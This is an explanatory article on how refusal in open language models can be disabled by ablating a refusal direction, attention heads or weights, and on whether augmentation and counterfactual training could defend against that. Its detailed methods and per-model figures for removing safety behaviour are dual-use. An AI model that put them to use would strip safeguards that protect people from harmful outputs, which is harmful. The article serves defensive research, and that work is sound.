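# Can data augmentation and counterfactual training protect language models from attacks on specific internal components?

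## Attacks on internal components and the defences training offers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, then for a shorter period on examples of how it should answer people. This later training teaches it to refuse requests for help with something harmful. Refusal is the best-studied behaviour that depends on a small part of the network. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues deleted a single direction from the internal signals of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 100% to 20.7%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 47.5 to 46.8.

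In a component-targeted attack, the attacker picks out a particular internal part of a model and disables or alters it. The attacker can do this through the input, the activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) or the weights (the numbers set by training). A defender who relies on training acts before anyone else has the model, by changing the examples it learns from or how it learns from them.

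### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token of the text, hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an embedding, a stored entry for that token. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At layer $l$ the update is

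$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}.$$

An attention block consists of attention heads working in parallel, 32 to a layer in Llama-2-7B. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from them, and passes on the result $r_h$. The usual description stacks the results of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum:

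$$\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} = W_O\,[r_1; \dots; r_H] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r_h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_h.$$

Ablation removes a head by replacing its output $O_h$ with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and letting the rest of the network run. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that the average is less likely than zero to push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

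The per-head sum is exact within a layer, but later layers read from the residual stream, so removing a head from layer 10 changes the input to every head from layer 11 onwards. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) point out in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that other components may then make up for the missing one. Some architectures also rescale the block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that omitting this step in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, made the per-head sum about three times the true total.

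Removing a single attention head usually has little effect. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2019 test of all 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, in which the majority contributed minimally. The exceptions include task-specific heads, whose removal harms one task much more than others. But if two heads do the same job, the harm appears only when both are removed. This redundancy makes the important heads harder to find, so a defender would want to create it.

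### Three routes to a component

Text alone can suppress an attention head. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the eight heads of Qwen 1.8B Chat that contributed most to refusal. On a harmful request, these heads normally attend to the instruction. When the researchers appended an optimised string, the heads attended to the string instead and their contribution to refusal dropped sharply. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. The test covered only one model and one optimised string, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, later found the pattern in Llama-2 across several families of attack prompts. Different attacks weakened different heads, and one family raised the contribution of one of them. An attacker who has a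 suitable text only needs to be able to send it to the model. Some methods find such text through repeated queries, while others follow the model's gradients and so require access to its weights.

To change activations at run time, an attacker must control the program that runs the model, so that they can intercept and alter a vector between two layers. Someone running a downloaded model can do this, but a customer using a hosted model over the internet cannot. The alteration lasts only as long as the program applies it.

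An edit to the weights is permanent, and the edited model runs on ordinary software. Making the edit requires a copy of the weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. For an attention head, setting $O_h$ to zero at run time gives the same outputs as setting the block $W_O^h$ to zero in the file.

Which defences are useful depends on the attacker's access to the model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *INSEP* that the operator of a hosted model can filter inputs, limit and monitor queries, and cut a user off. None of these measures is available once an attacker has downloaded a copy, and the attacker can then take as long as they like. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuronGuard* that prompt filters don't help against someone who removes neurons (the individual units of a layer) directly. They regard fine-tuning, the further training a developer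 does before release, as the developer's last chance to act. That seems right for open models, and it is the reason to expect so much of training as a defence.

### The refusal direction

Run a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and average each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

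$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert.$$

Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 prompts of each kind, for every layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, and kept the candidate that controlled refusal best. In 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, taking the direction away led the models to answer harmful requests. Adding it led them to refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Taking it away means directional ablation, which subtracts from each vector its component along $\hat r$, at every layer and every position:

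$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x.$$

Applying the same projection to every matrix that adds to the residual stream has an equivalent effect. This weight edit, called abliteration, is the attack in the Llama-2 example above.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched with gradients instead of averages and found cones of directions that control refusal, as well as several directions that control it independently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, with further refusal components remaining after ablation. The effect of removing a direction also depends on where it is removed. When Reblitz-Richardson projected the refusal direction out at a single layer of OLMo-3, the model refused 78 of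 100 harmful requests, up from 62. It newly refused 33 and newly answered 17. Editing the weights of the same model did remove refusal.

How does a direction relate to heads? Since the residual stream is a sum, so is its projection onto $\hat r$:

$$\hat r \cdot x^{(l)} = \hat r \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{\text{earlier heads}} \hat r \cdot O_h + \sum_{\text{earlier MLPs}} \hat r \cdot \mathrm{MLP},$$

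where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Each term is what one component writes to the direction. One can go a step further back, as *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) does, and work out which part of a head's input ends up along $\hat r$, because the map from the values a head picks up to the output it writes is linear.

Many components can write to the refusal direction. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson attributes 45% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution to the top ten heads and 80% to the top 67; MLPs supply 38% of the total write. Siu and colleagues studied whole attention and MLP blocks in four other models. By intervening on 28% to 48% of the blocks before the direction, they could reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it. Huang and colleagues nonetheless got harmful answers from Llama-3 after masking 50 of its 1,024 heads. These results need not conflict,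 since the measures and models differ, and a behaviour with many contributors can still fail when the largest few are removed.

Evidence about directions is therefore only indirect evidence about heads, because a defence that withstands one kind of ablation may still fail against the other. Directional ablation removes the component along $\hat r$ from every head's output, while head ablation removes the entire output of a few heads and leaves the other heads' contributions to $\hat r$ intact. A model in which fifty heads all write refusal along one direction would survive the loss of any five heads, but would stop refusing if that direction were projected out. If only five heads wrote refusal, along three independent directions, the model could lose any one direction and still refuse, but it could not lose all five heads.

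### What a defender can change in training

Data augmentation expands the training set with altered copies of existing examples or new answers to them. Brugere and colleagues, for instance, paraphrased harmful prompts and translated them into another language and back. They kept a new version only if an automatic judge rated it equivalent to the original and a safety classifier still marked it unsafe. These checks are needed because a paraphrase that has lost its harmful meaning teaches the model the wrong answer.

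A counterfactual pair is two examples that differ in as little as possible but require different answers. For example, a request for help embezzling from an employer can be paired with a request for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. The model cannot use the shared wording to decide which one to refuse, so it has to use the difference.

Regularisation adds a penalty or random noise during training to discourage a model from relying on a few features, weights or units. It may penalise large weights. It may also add noise through dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, or head dropout, which switches off whole attention heads at random.

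Adversarial training looks for the worst alteration of each example and trains on that. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) sets out the standard form, due to Madry and colleagues, which chooses the weights that minimise expected loss under the most damaging perturbations from an allowed set. In practice, a few steps of gradient ascent approximate these perturbations. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) treats this as worst-case augmentation. Adversarial training sacrifices some ordinary performance. Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, describes worst-case training as robust but often too conservative, and average-case training as accurate but brittle.

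### The problem stated formally

Let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, and $f_{\theta\setminus S}$ the same model with a set $S$ of components removed. Let $L$ be the loss on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. Against an attacker who can remove up to $k$ components, the defender wants

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|S|\le k} L\big(f_{\theta\setminus S}(x),\,y\big)\Big].$$

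The inputs must include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. For attacks on directions, $S$ is a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and removing it means projecting it out.

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker can choose a different set for each prompt. Huang and colleagues test models this way, ranking the heads again for each harmful prompt. An attacker who edits the weights must use one set for all prompts and can do no more damage than one who chooses a set per prompt, so a low value here limits the damage from both. The attacker also acts after the defender. In Brugere and colleagues' threat model, the defender trains once, before release, and the attacker then estimates the refusal direction from the finished model using their own prompts. A list of critical heads made before training may be out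 of date by then.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a model of realistic size. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million triples. Every test therefore uses a shortcut to find a damaging set of heads, and a poor shortcut makes the model look safer than it is.

Ordinary data augmentation solves a different problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

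where $a$ is an alteration drawn at random from a collection $A$. It takes an average where the defender needs a maximum, and it never removes a component. Replacing the average with the worst alteration, as adversarial training on inputs does, repairs only half of this.

A toy case demonstrates the gap. Suppose two heads each output 1 on every harmful prompt, however it is phrased, and 0 on every harmless one, and the model refuses when its score exceeds 0.5. Model A's score is twice the first head's output, and Model B's is the sum of both heads' outputs. Both models score 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, so their losses are equal on any dataset, augmented or not, and no data can favour B. If the first head is removed, A's score on harmful prompts falls to 0 and it answers all of them, while B's falls to 1 and it still refuses. A penalty on squared weights would favour B, whose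 squared weights sum to 2 compared with 4 for A, which is the intuition behind regularisation. B also fails if both heads are removed ($k = 2$).

For augmentation to help by itself, altering the input would have to do to the model roughly what the attack does. Suppose that for every set $S$ of up to $k$ components there is an alteration $a_S$ for which the loss on $a_S(x)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss on $x$ with $S$ removed, and that each $a_S$ turns up in training with probability at least $p$. If the average loss over altered inputs is $\eta$, then, since losses are never negative,

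$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|S|\le k} L\big(f_{\theta\setminus S}(x),\,y\big)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{p} + \varepsilon.$$

Either term can be large enough to make the guarantee useless. If the right alteration appears once in a hundred samples, the first term is already a hundred times the training loss. And $\varepsilon$ is small only if the altered inputs silence the targeted components. The Qwen experiment of Arditi and colleagues suggests that some inputs nearly do this, at least for the heads that matter most to refusal, but those inputs were found by deliberate search. Random additions of the same length left the refusal signal high, and there is little reason to expect a paraphrase to lower it more.

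The condition must also hold after training, which is harder. When a string draws the important heads' attention away from the instruction, training can lower the loss in two ways. It can make other heads contribute to refusal, which is the redundancy the defender wants. Or it can teach the same heads to ignore the string. The input then no longer imitates removing those heads, and the model depends on them as much as before.

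Data might still help by changing where in the network the behaviour sits. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspect that short, uniform refusals concentrate the refusal signal, and that longer, more varied refusals would spread it out. Gao and colleagues expect little from ordinary refusal training, which they say only strengthens the neurons that already carry refusal. They instead build the removal of those neurons into the training loss.

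## Finding the heads a task depends on

A defender can measure how exposed a behaviour is before changing anything in training. They rank the attention heads by how much the task depends on them, then remove them in that order and record how quickly the model fails at the task. Ranking is the harder step because the obvious method is slow and the faster ones rest on assumptions that don't always hold.

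### Removing one head at a time

The direct method removes a single head $h$ from the model $M$, runs what is left on a test set for the task $T$, and records the fall in accuracy:

$$\Delta_h = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M\setminus\{h\}).$$

The defender then restores the head and moves on to the next. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a full ranking takes 1,024 passes through the test set. A greedy search for a set of five heads permanently removes the head whose removal hurts performance most, re-ranks the rest, and repeats until it has five, which takes about 5,100 passes.

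Testing for refusal makes each pass slower, because the model has to write out an answer before anyone can tell whether it refused. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) estimated that one full round on Llama-2-7B-Chat would take about 850 hours on a single GPU. Their substitute method took six hours. It collects the model's final-layer activations on a set of harmful prompts, finds the main directions in which they vary, and ranks each head by how far removing it rotates those directions.

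The result can depend on how the tester removes a head. For arithmetic problems, replacing a head's output with zero or with its average makes hardly any difference. For refusal, Zhou and colleagues compared two other operations: shrinking the head's output almost to nothing, and flattening its attention so that it gives every token so far the same weight but still produces output. On one set of harmful prompts, flattening the attention of Llama-2's top-ranked head raised the share of requests the model answered by 63 percentage points. Shrinking the output of up to five heads, ranked for that operation, raised it by at most 3 points. The top-ten lists for the two operations had few heads in common.

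Zhou and colleagues suspect that the network is redundant, so other parts of it may preserve a silenced head's influence. But a flattened head, unlike a silenced one, also passes misleading information to later layers, which could also explain the gap. Either way, a defender who tested this model only by silencing a few fixed heads would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

### Copying activations between runs

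Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different prompt. The early demonstrations used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo gave the model a three-word name followed by an opening bracket, and it had to supply the initials. After "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", for instance, it should produce "O".

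To find the heads behind the third letter, they replaced the third word with another, ran the model on the altered prompt, and copied one head's output from that run into the original. If the head carries the initial of the third word, the model becomes less sure of the right letter. They measured this by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right letter minus its highest score for any other capital. With $D$ for that difference, $x$ for the original prompt and $x'$ for the altered one, the effect of head $h$ is

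$$D(x) - D\big(x;\; O_h \leftarrow O_h(x')\big).$$

Eight heads, about 5% of the total, were enough for the task. When the researchers replaced the output of all the other heads with averages, the model did as well as before, or slightly better.

The two prompts are a counterfactual pair. Patching has an advantage over zeroing because it copies in a value that the head really produces. But the choice of pair limits what patching can detect. A head that contributes the same amount to both prompts will seem irrelevant, however much the task depends on it. To rank heads for refusal, the defender would need pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless requests, and the ranking would be only as good as those pairs.

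In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the same three researchers, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, searched for third words that made GPT-2 give the wrong letter, and collected 1,000 failures. Words beginning with A were about six times as common among these failures as in the original data, and words beginning with S about three times. Since the model's final scores are approximately a sum of its components' contributions, the researchers could calculate each head's share of the error. One of the three heads that mattered most for getting the letter right had the largest share. On words beginning with A or S, it kept pushing the model towards Q. This is a toy task on a very small model, but it shows that a head a behaviour depends on can also be its weakest point.

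### Removing random subsets

If only a few heads matter, testing them one by one wastes most of the effort. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, remove a random subset of heads in each run and work out afterwards which heads were to blame. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the accuracy in that run. The method assumes that the effects of separate heads roughly add up:

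$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $x_j$ the change due to removing head $j$. It then estimates the effects from $m$ runs by solving

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,x}\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |x_j|.$$

The last term penalises every nonzero effect, so the solution attributes the losses to a few heads. This allows 100 measurements to provide useful information about 1,024 unknowns. For mathematics on Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 100 runs switched off about 20 heads (2%), so each head was off in about two runs.

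Bair and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four capabilities, removing the five top-ranked heads in every case. In the table, "Other tasks" is the average over four general benchmarks, and each range runs from the least affected model to the most affected.

| Capability | Loss on the task (percentage points) | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
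| Writing code (MBPP) | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing on request | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

The mathematics result is the most convincing. Disabling the five heads found on GSM8K also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so their importance is not limited to one set of questions. The swearing test had only 12 prompts, and for some models its results varied by 30 points between repeats. Bair and colleagues also conclude that abilities are more concentrated in larger models, but their figures only partly support this. On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 60.5 points, while the 14-billion-parameter one lost 23.3.

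On Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the five heads that the shortcut found in 100 runs lowered the GSM8K score by about 41 points on average and 48 at best. The top five from ranking every head separately lowered it by 48 points, and those from the greedy search by 55. The methods agree much less about which heads to pick. With 100 runs, the shortcut recovered on average a third of the top five from the separate ranking, and with 300 runs just over half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the drop (35 points together) and that the ranking below them is close to noise. A defender can therefore use such a list to estimate how exposed a task is, but the fourth and fifth heads on it are too unreliable to build a defence around.

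### Scoring heads by the refusal direction

For refusal there is a cheaper method, which removes nothing. Huang and colleagues run the model once on a harmful prompt and measure how much each head writes along the refusal direction $r$ at the last token:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

If $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, then a head that writes $(6, 8)$ scores $|18 + 32|/5 = 10$. A head that writes $(4, -3)$ scores $|12 - 12|/5 = 0$ because its output, though as long as $r$, is at right angles to it.

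Because the score uses an absolute value, a head that writes $(-6, -8)$ also scores 10, although it pushes against refusal and removing it would make the model refuse more. Keeping the sign would distinguish heads that push against refusal from those that push toward it. The score also measures only what a head writes, not what happens when the head is removed. A head could score zero and still supply information that a later head needs to write refusal. The score is therefore a quick way to choose candidates, but the defender still has to remove them and check how refusal changes.

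### Exposure curves

With a ranking $h_1, h_2, \dots$ in hand, the defender removes the first head, then the first two, and so on. If $P$ is performance on the task, the exposure curve is

$$C(k) = P\big(f_{\theta\setminus\{h_1,\dots,h_k\}}\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The control is the same curve for $k$ heads chosen at random, averaged over several draws. If the ranked curve falls steeply and the random one doesn't, few heads carry the task. Here is the curve that Bair and colleagues measured for mathematics on Llama-3.1-8B:

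| Heads removed | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | – |
| 1 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 47.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 44.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 38.9 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 30.1 | −1.1 |

The first head alone accounts for more than half of the damage. Five random heads account for a drop of about 6 points, with a spread almost as large.

The column for other tasks is as necessary as the random control. Most of the models have what Bair and colleagues call universal heads, usually in the first two layers, whose removal badly damages performance on nearly every task. Removing one of them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks, and left the model repeating itself. A head like that would top any list of mathematics heads without having much to do with mathematics. Universal heads also make a purely random control a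 little too lenient. If the ranked heads are mostly in early layers, where damage spreads furthest, it is fairer to compare them with random heads from the same layers.

A steep curve proves that the model is exposed. A flat one may only mean that the ranking missed a more damaging set.

A useful refusal curve would count refusals, harmful answers and unusable text separately. Removing many heads eventually breaks the model, and because broken text is not harmful, the model then seems to get safer. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the share of harmful requests answered peaked with about three heads removed and then declined, because they counted nonsense as a failed attack. Huang and colleagues stop their curves at 200 heads, where outputs become very short or incoherent. In their tests, Qwen-7B-Chat replied that it did not understand the question in 4% of cases with 100 heads removed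 and in 46% with 200.

### How concentrated refusal is

Zhou and colleagues report the most extreme figures. When they flattened one head in Llama-2-7B-Chat, chosen separately for each prompt, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on the same base, the share rose from 27% to 55%. Targeting the same three heads for every prompt raised Llama-2's share to about 72%, though those heads hold only 0.018% of its parameters. When the researchers tested each of the 1,024 heads on its own, most had a negligible effect.

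I would not take those percentages as exact.

The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so evasive or useless replies counted as harmful too. They also used a plain question-and-answer template instead of Llama-2's chat format, and the model may refuse less firmly outside the format it was trained on. But neither choice explains why one head matters so much when hundreds of others hardly matter.

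Zhou and colleagues restored the attention weights that the aligned Llama-2 had before safety training and left everything else unchanged. The model stayed nearly as safe. Llama-2 and Vicuna also share many of their most important safety heads. Both results suggest that the heads were in place after pretraining and that safety training made use of them. If so, the weak points of ordinary refusal training come from the base model, and an attacker could look for them in another model built on the same base.

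Huang and colleagues, using the direction score and a separate safety model as judge, also find that safety behavior is concentrated in a few heads. In Llama-2, the same few heads ranked among the 50 highest-scoring for all 50 harmful prompts. That consistency suits an attack on the weights, which changes the same heads for every prompt.

Attacks through text leave part of the model's refusal system working. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* started from about 10,000 attack prompts and kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one: 378 for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. It then compared how much each head contributed to refusal on harmless, plainly harmful and disguised requests. Of the 416 heads examined in Llama-3, 118 distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Under attack, the contributions of 80 of these heads stayed about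 the same, 21 dropped and 17 rose. The split in Llama-2 was similar, with 43 staying about the same, 20 dropping and 19 rising.

To test whether the drop causes the failure, they pushed the outputs of the suppressed heads away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Doing this to eight heads was enough to make Llama-3 answer 95% of the requests and Llama-2 answer 82%. Doing it to about 20 random heads gave 4% and 10%. This intervention is stronger than removing heads, because it makes their outputs reduce refusal instead of only eliminating their contribution. The eight heads are therefore not comparable with the 50 that Huang and colleagues masked.

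The heads that keep responding are more encouraging. A detector that reads such signals from inside Gemma-2B, with no extra training, averaged an F1 score of 0.85 (1 is perfect) on ten benchmarks of harmful prompts. Judging the same prompts by whether the model refused gave 0.47. The model therefore has redundant signals of harm, but they have too little influence on whether it refuses. If training can tie refusal to signals that already survive an attack, it might have less to build than the ablation results suggest. The study did not train a model to do this.

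### When removing a head helps

Some heads reduce a model's accuracy under attack. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, to label comments as toxic or not. They used Jigsaw, a dataset of comments by people, and ToxiGen, a dataset written by a language model. Word substitutions chosen to mislead the classifiers reduced their accuracy to almost zero. The researchers then removed each head in turn and looked for those whose removal led the model to classify the attacked examples correctly.

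On Jigsaw, removing one head restored 70 points of accuracy on attacked text in RoBERTa and 50 in BERT. On ToxiGen, it restored about 24 points in both models. In Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, it restored 37 points. For the four smaller classifiers, heads chosen using half of the attacked examples worked equally well on the other half.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compared removal with data augmentation, here meaning further training on a mix of clean and attacked text:

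| Classifier and data | Attacked text, two heads removed | Attacked text, augmentation | Clean text: original / heads removed / augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% | 65.8% | 94.9 / 94.7 / 88.7% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% | 59.1% | 94.5 / 93.9 / 83.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% | 45.3% | 82.3 / 81.4 / 82.9% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% | 58.9% | 86.2 / 85.5 / 86.5% |

They explain the reversal by how concentrated the task is in particular heads. A single head dominates the task on Jigsaw, and augmentation disturbs it, greatly reducing ordinary accuracy. On ToxiGen, many heads contribute, and augmentation helps without reducing ordinary accuracy. If that is right, a defender could use an exposure curve to judge in advance whether augmentation is worth trying.

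The Jigsaw results need more care, though, because only 7.9% of the comments were toxic. A classifier that called everything harmless would score 92% on clean text and would also do well on attacked text, which was mostly harmless too. The removed heads mostly detect toxicity. When the researchers raised the toxic share of the test set from 10% to 90%, the drop in RoBERTa's score from removing two heads grew from under 2 points to 37. Part of the apparent recovery therefore comes from the classifier having stopped flagging comments. RoBERTa on ToxiGen is a fairer test, since its attacked examples were split almost evenly between toxic and harmless, and augmentation did twice as well as removal there.

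### What a ranking can miss

Backup heads, which a good defence tries to create, also mislead these rankings. If either of two heads is enough for refusal, removing one at a time has little effect, so both rank near the bottom and a greedy search is unlikely to start with either. Removing random subsets hardly helps. If each run removes 2% of the heads, both are removed together about once in 2,500 runs, and Bair and colleagues typically used 100 or 200. They treat such interactions between heads as noise. That seems fair for mathematics, since a rival method that does model interactions did not find a more damaging set in the three layers it searched. But the more redundancy a defence creates, the less accurate it is to assume that the heads' effects add up, and the model will look safer because the rankings miss heads that matter.

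The direction score can reveal some backups, since two heads that write refusal will both score high. A high-scoring head whose removal changes nothing probably has a substitute. A head that starts to write refusal only after another is removed is harder to find, and the defender has to score the heads again after each removal. It is unclear how common either kind of backup is in refusal. The best-documented case is still the GPT-2 acronym task, where García-Carrasco and colleagues found that information about the previous letter reached the important heads by two routes, one from the letter already written and a weaker one from the word itself.

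A head can also have more than one function, and some of the acronym heads took part in two separate steps of the task. In the two smallest Llama models, Bair and colleagues found a head whose removal cut the score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to the level of guessing. The head probably handles the multiple-choice format that WMDP shares with MMLU, rather than storing the hazardous knowledge, because removing it also cut the MMLU score to the level of guessing while the models could still do other language tasks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, no small set of heads had a large effect on WMDP.

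Finally, the studies disagree about where the safety heads are. Zhou and colleagues find the most important one in layer 2 of Llama-2. *Robust Harmful Features* places more than 60% of the suppressed heads in layers 0 to 3, and most of the heads that respond more strongly under attack in layers 5 to 12. Huang and colleagues find theirs in the middle and upper layers. All three studies tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

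The methods probably account for much of it. Huang and colleagues score what a head writes directly along the refusal direction, and a head in layer 2 may contribute only by passing on information that later heads turn into refusal. *Robust Harmful Features* follows the direction backwards to find such heads. If $u^{(l)}$ is the direction that matters at layer $l$, and $W_V^h$ is the matrix with which head $h$ reads from the residual stream, then the direction to look for one layer earlier is

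$$u^{(l-1)} = \sum_h \big(W_O^h W_V^h\big)^{\top} u^{(l)}.$$

This finds early heads, but the search leaves out the MLPs and starts at layer 12 in Llama-3 and layer 14 in Llama-2, so it cannot find any head above those layers. Results from Llama Guard 2 hint that both camps are partly right. The heads it needs for clean text lie in layers 7 to 14, while four of the five heads most vulnerable to attack lie in layers 0 and 1. Until someone compares all these rankings on one model, using the same kind of removal, a defender has little reason to restrict protective training to one band of layers.

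## Training on perturbed inputs

A defender can train on altered prompts without knowing which heads matter, which is useful while rankings of the heads differ. The defender alters a prompt whose correct answer is known, checks that the answer is still correct, and trains the model to give it for both versions. (Edits that change the correct answer produce counterfactual pairs.) The alterations include typos, swapped tokens, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. The defender can also write the first few words of the model's answer, so that it begins by agreeing to a request it should refuse, and train the model to refuse from there.

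Checking the altered prompts removes many of them. Brugere and colleagues started with 1,627 harmful prompts from three public collections. A language model wrote three paraphrases of each prompt and translated it into Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and back. After the equivalence judge and the safety classifier filtered the results, the pool held 5,056 prompts, including the originals. If every original gave six candidates, about 35% of the candidates passed.

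The safety classifier also biases which rewordings are kept. It rejects any that hide the harm well enough to escape detection, and those are probably the ones that most disturb the attention heads that detect harm. A defender who wants to disturb those heads should have people review the rejected rewordings.

### How an altered prompt could protect a head

Recall the toy models, which refuse when their score exceeds 0.5: Model A doubles the first head's output, and Model B adds the two heads' outputs together. Suppose an alteration lowers the first head's output from 1 to $1-\delta$ and leaves the second alone:

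$$s_A = 2 - 2\delta, \qquad s_B = 2 - \delta, \qquad \text{loss} = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(s - 0.5)}\big).$$

If the alteration silences the head ($\delta = 1$), A's loss is 0.97 and B's is 0.47, so training favours the model with a second route to refusal. If it barely affects the head ($\delta = 0.1$), the losses are 0.24 and 0.22, and the incentive to develop a second route is about 24 times smaller. At $\delta = 0$ the incentive disappears, however many altered prompts the defender adds.

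The alteration must also spare the second head. If it weakens both heads by the same amount, both models score $2 - 2\delta$ and training does not favor B. Garbling the whole prompt could therefore be as useless as changing one harmless word.

Most attention heads matter little on their own, so a model should have some available to form a second route. This doesn't establish that a short fine-tuning run can train them to do so.

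For refusal, a defender can estimate $\delta$ before training anything. Run the model on the original prompts and on the altered ones, and compare how much head $h$ writes along the refusal direction:

$$\delta_h(a) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[O_h(a(x)) \cdot \hat r\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[O_h(x) \cdot \hat r\big]}.$$

One pass over each set gives $\delta_h$ for every head, but the ratio means little for heads that don't write clearly towards refusal on the original prompts. An alteration is worth using if $\delta_h$ is large for the top-ranked heads and small for plausible substitutes. Like the direction score, this estimate misses early heads that only supply information to later ones.

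Changing the input can change which attention heads a model uses. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) gave each of BERT's 144 heads an adjustable gate and searched, one input at a time, for a small set of heads that reproduced the model's prediction. Usually 20 to 40 heads were enough, and a slight adversarial edit could lead to a very different set. But these edits had also changed the model's prediction, and the sets depend strongly on which class the model predicts, so the new prediction may explain part of the change in heads.

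*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) has a better example of a selective effect. It studies models that learn a task from solved examples in the prompt. Some heads identify the possible labels, while others match labels to texts. When the researchers scrambled or reversed the labels in the examples, removing the second group of heads no longer reduced accuracy and sometimes raised it. The first group still contributed, since the set of possible labels hadn't changed. The researchers altered prompts only at test time, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on such prompts would make a model rely less on the affected heads.

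### How heads of different types respond

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered Wikipedia passages in six ways and recorded how GPT-2's 144 attention heads responded. They scored each head on four functions. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, duplicate-token heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and induction heads attend to the tokens that followed those occurrences. Copying heads make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output.

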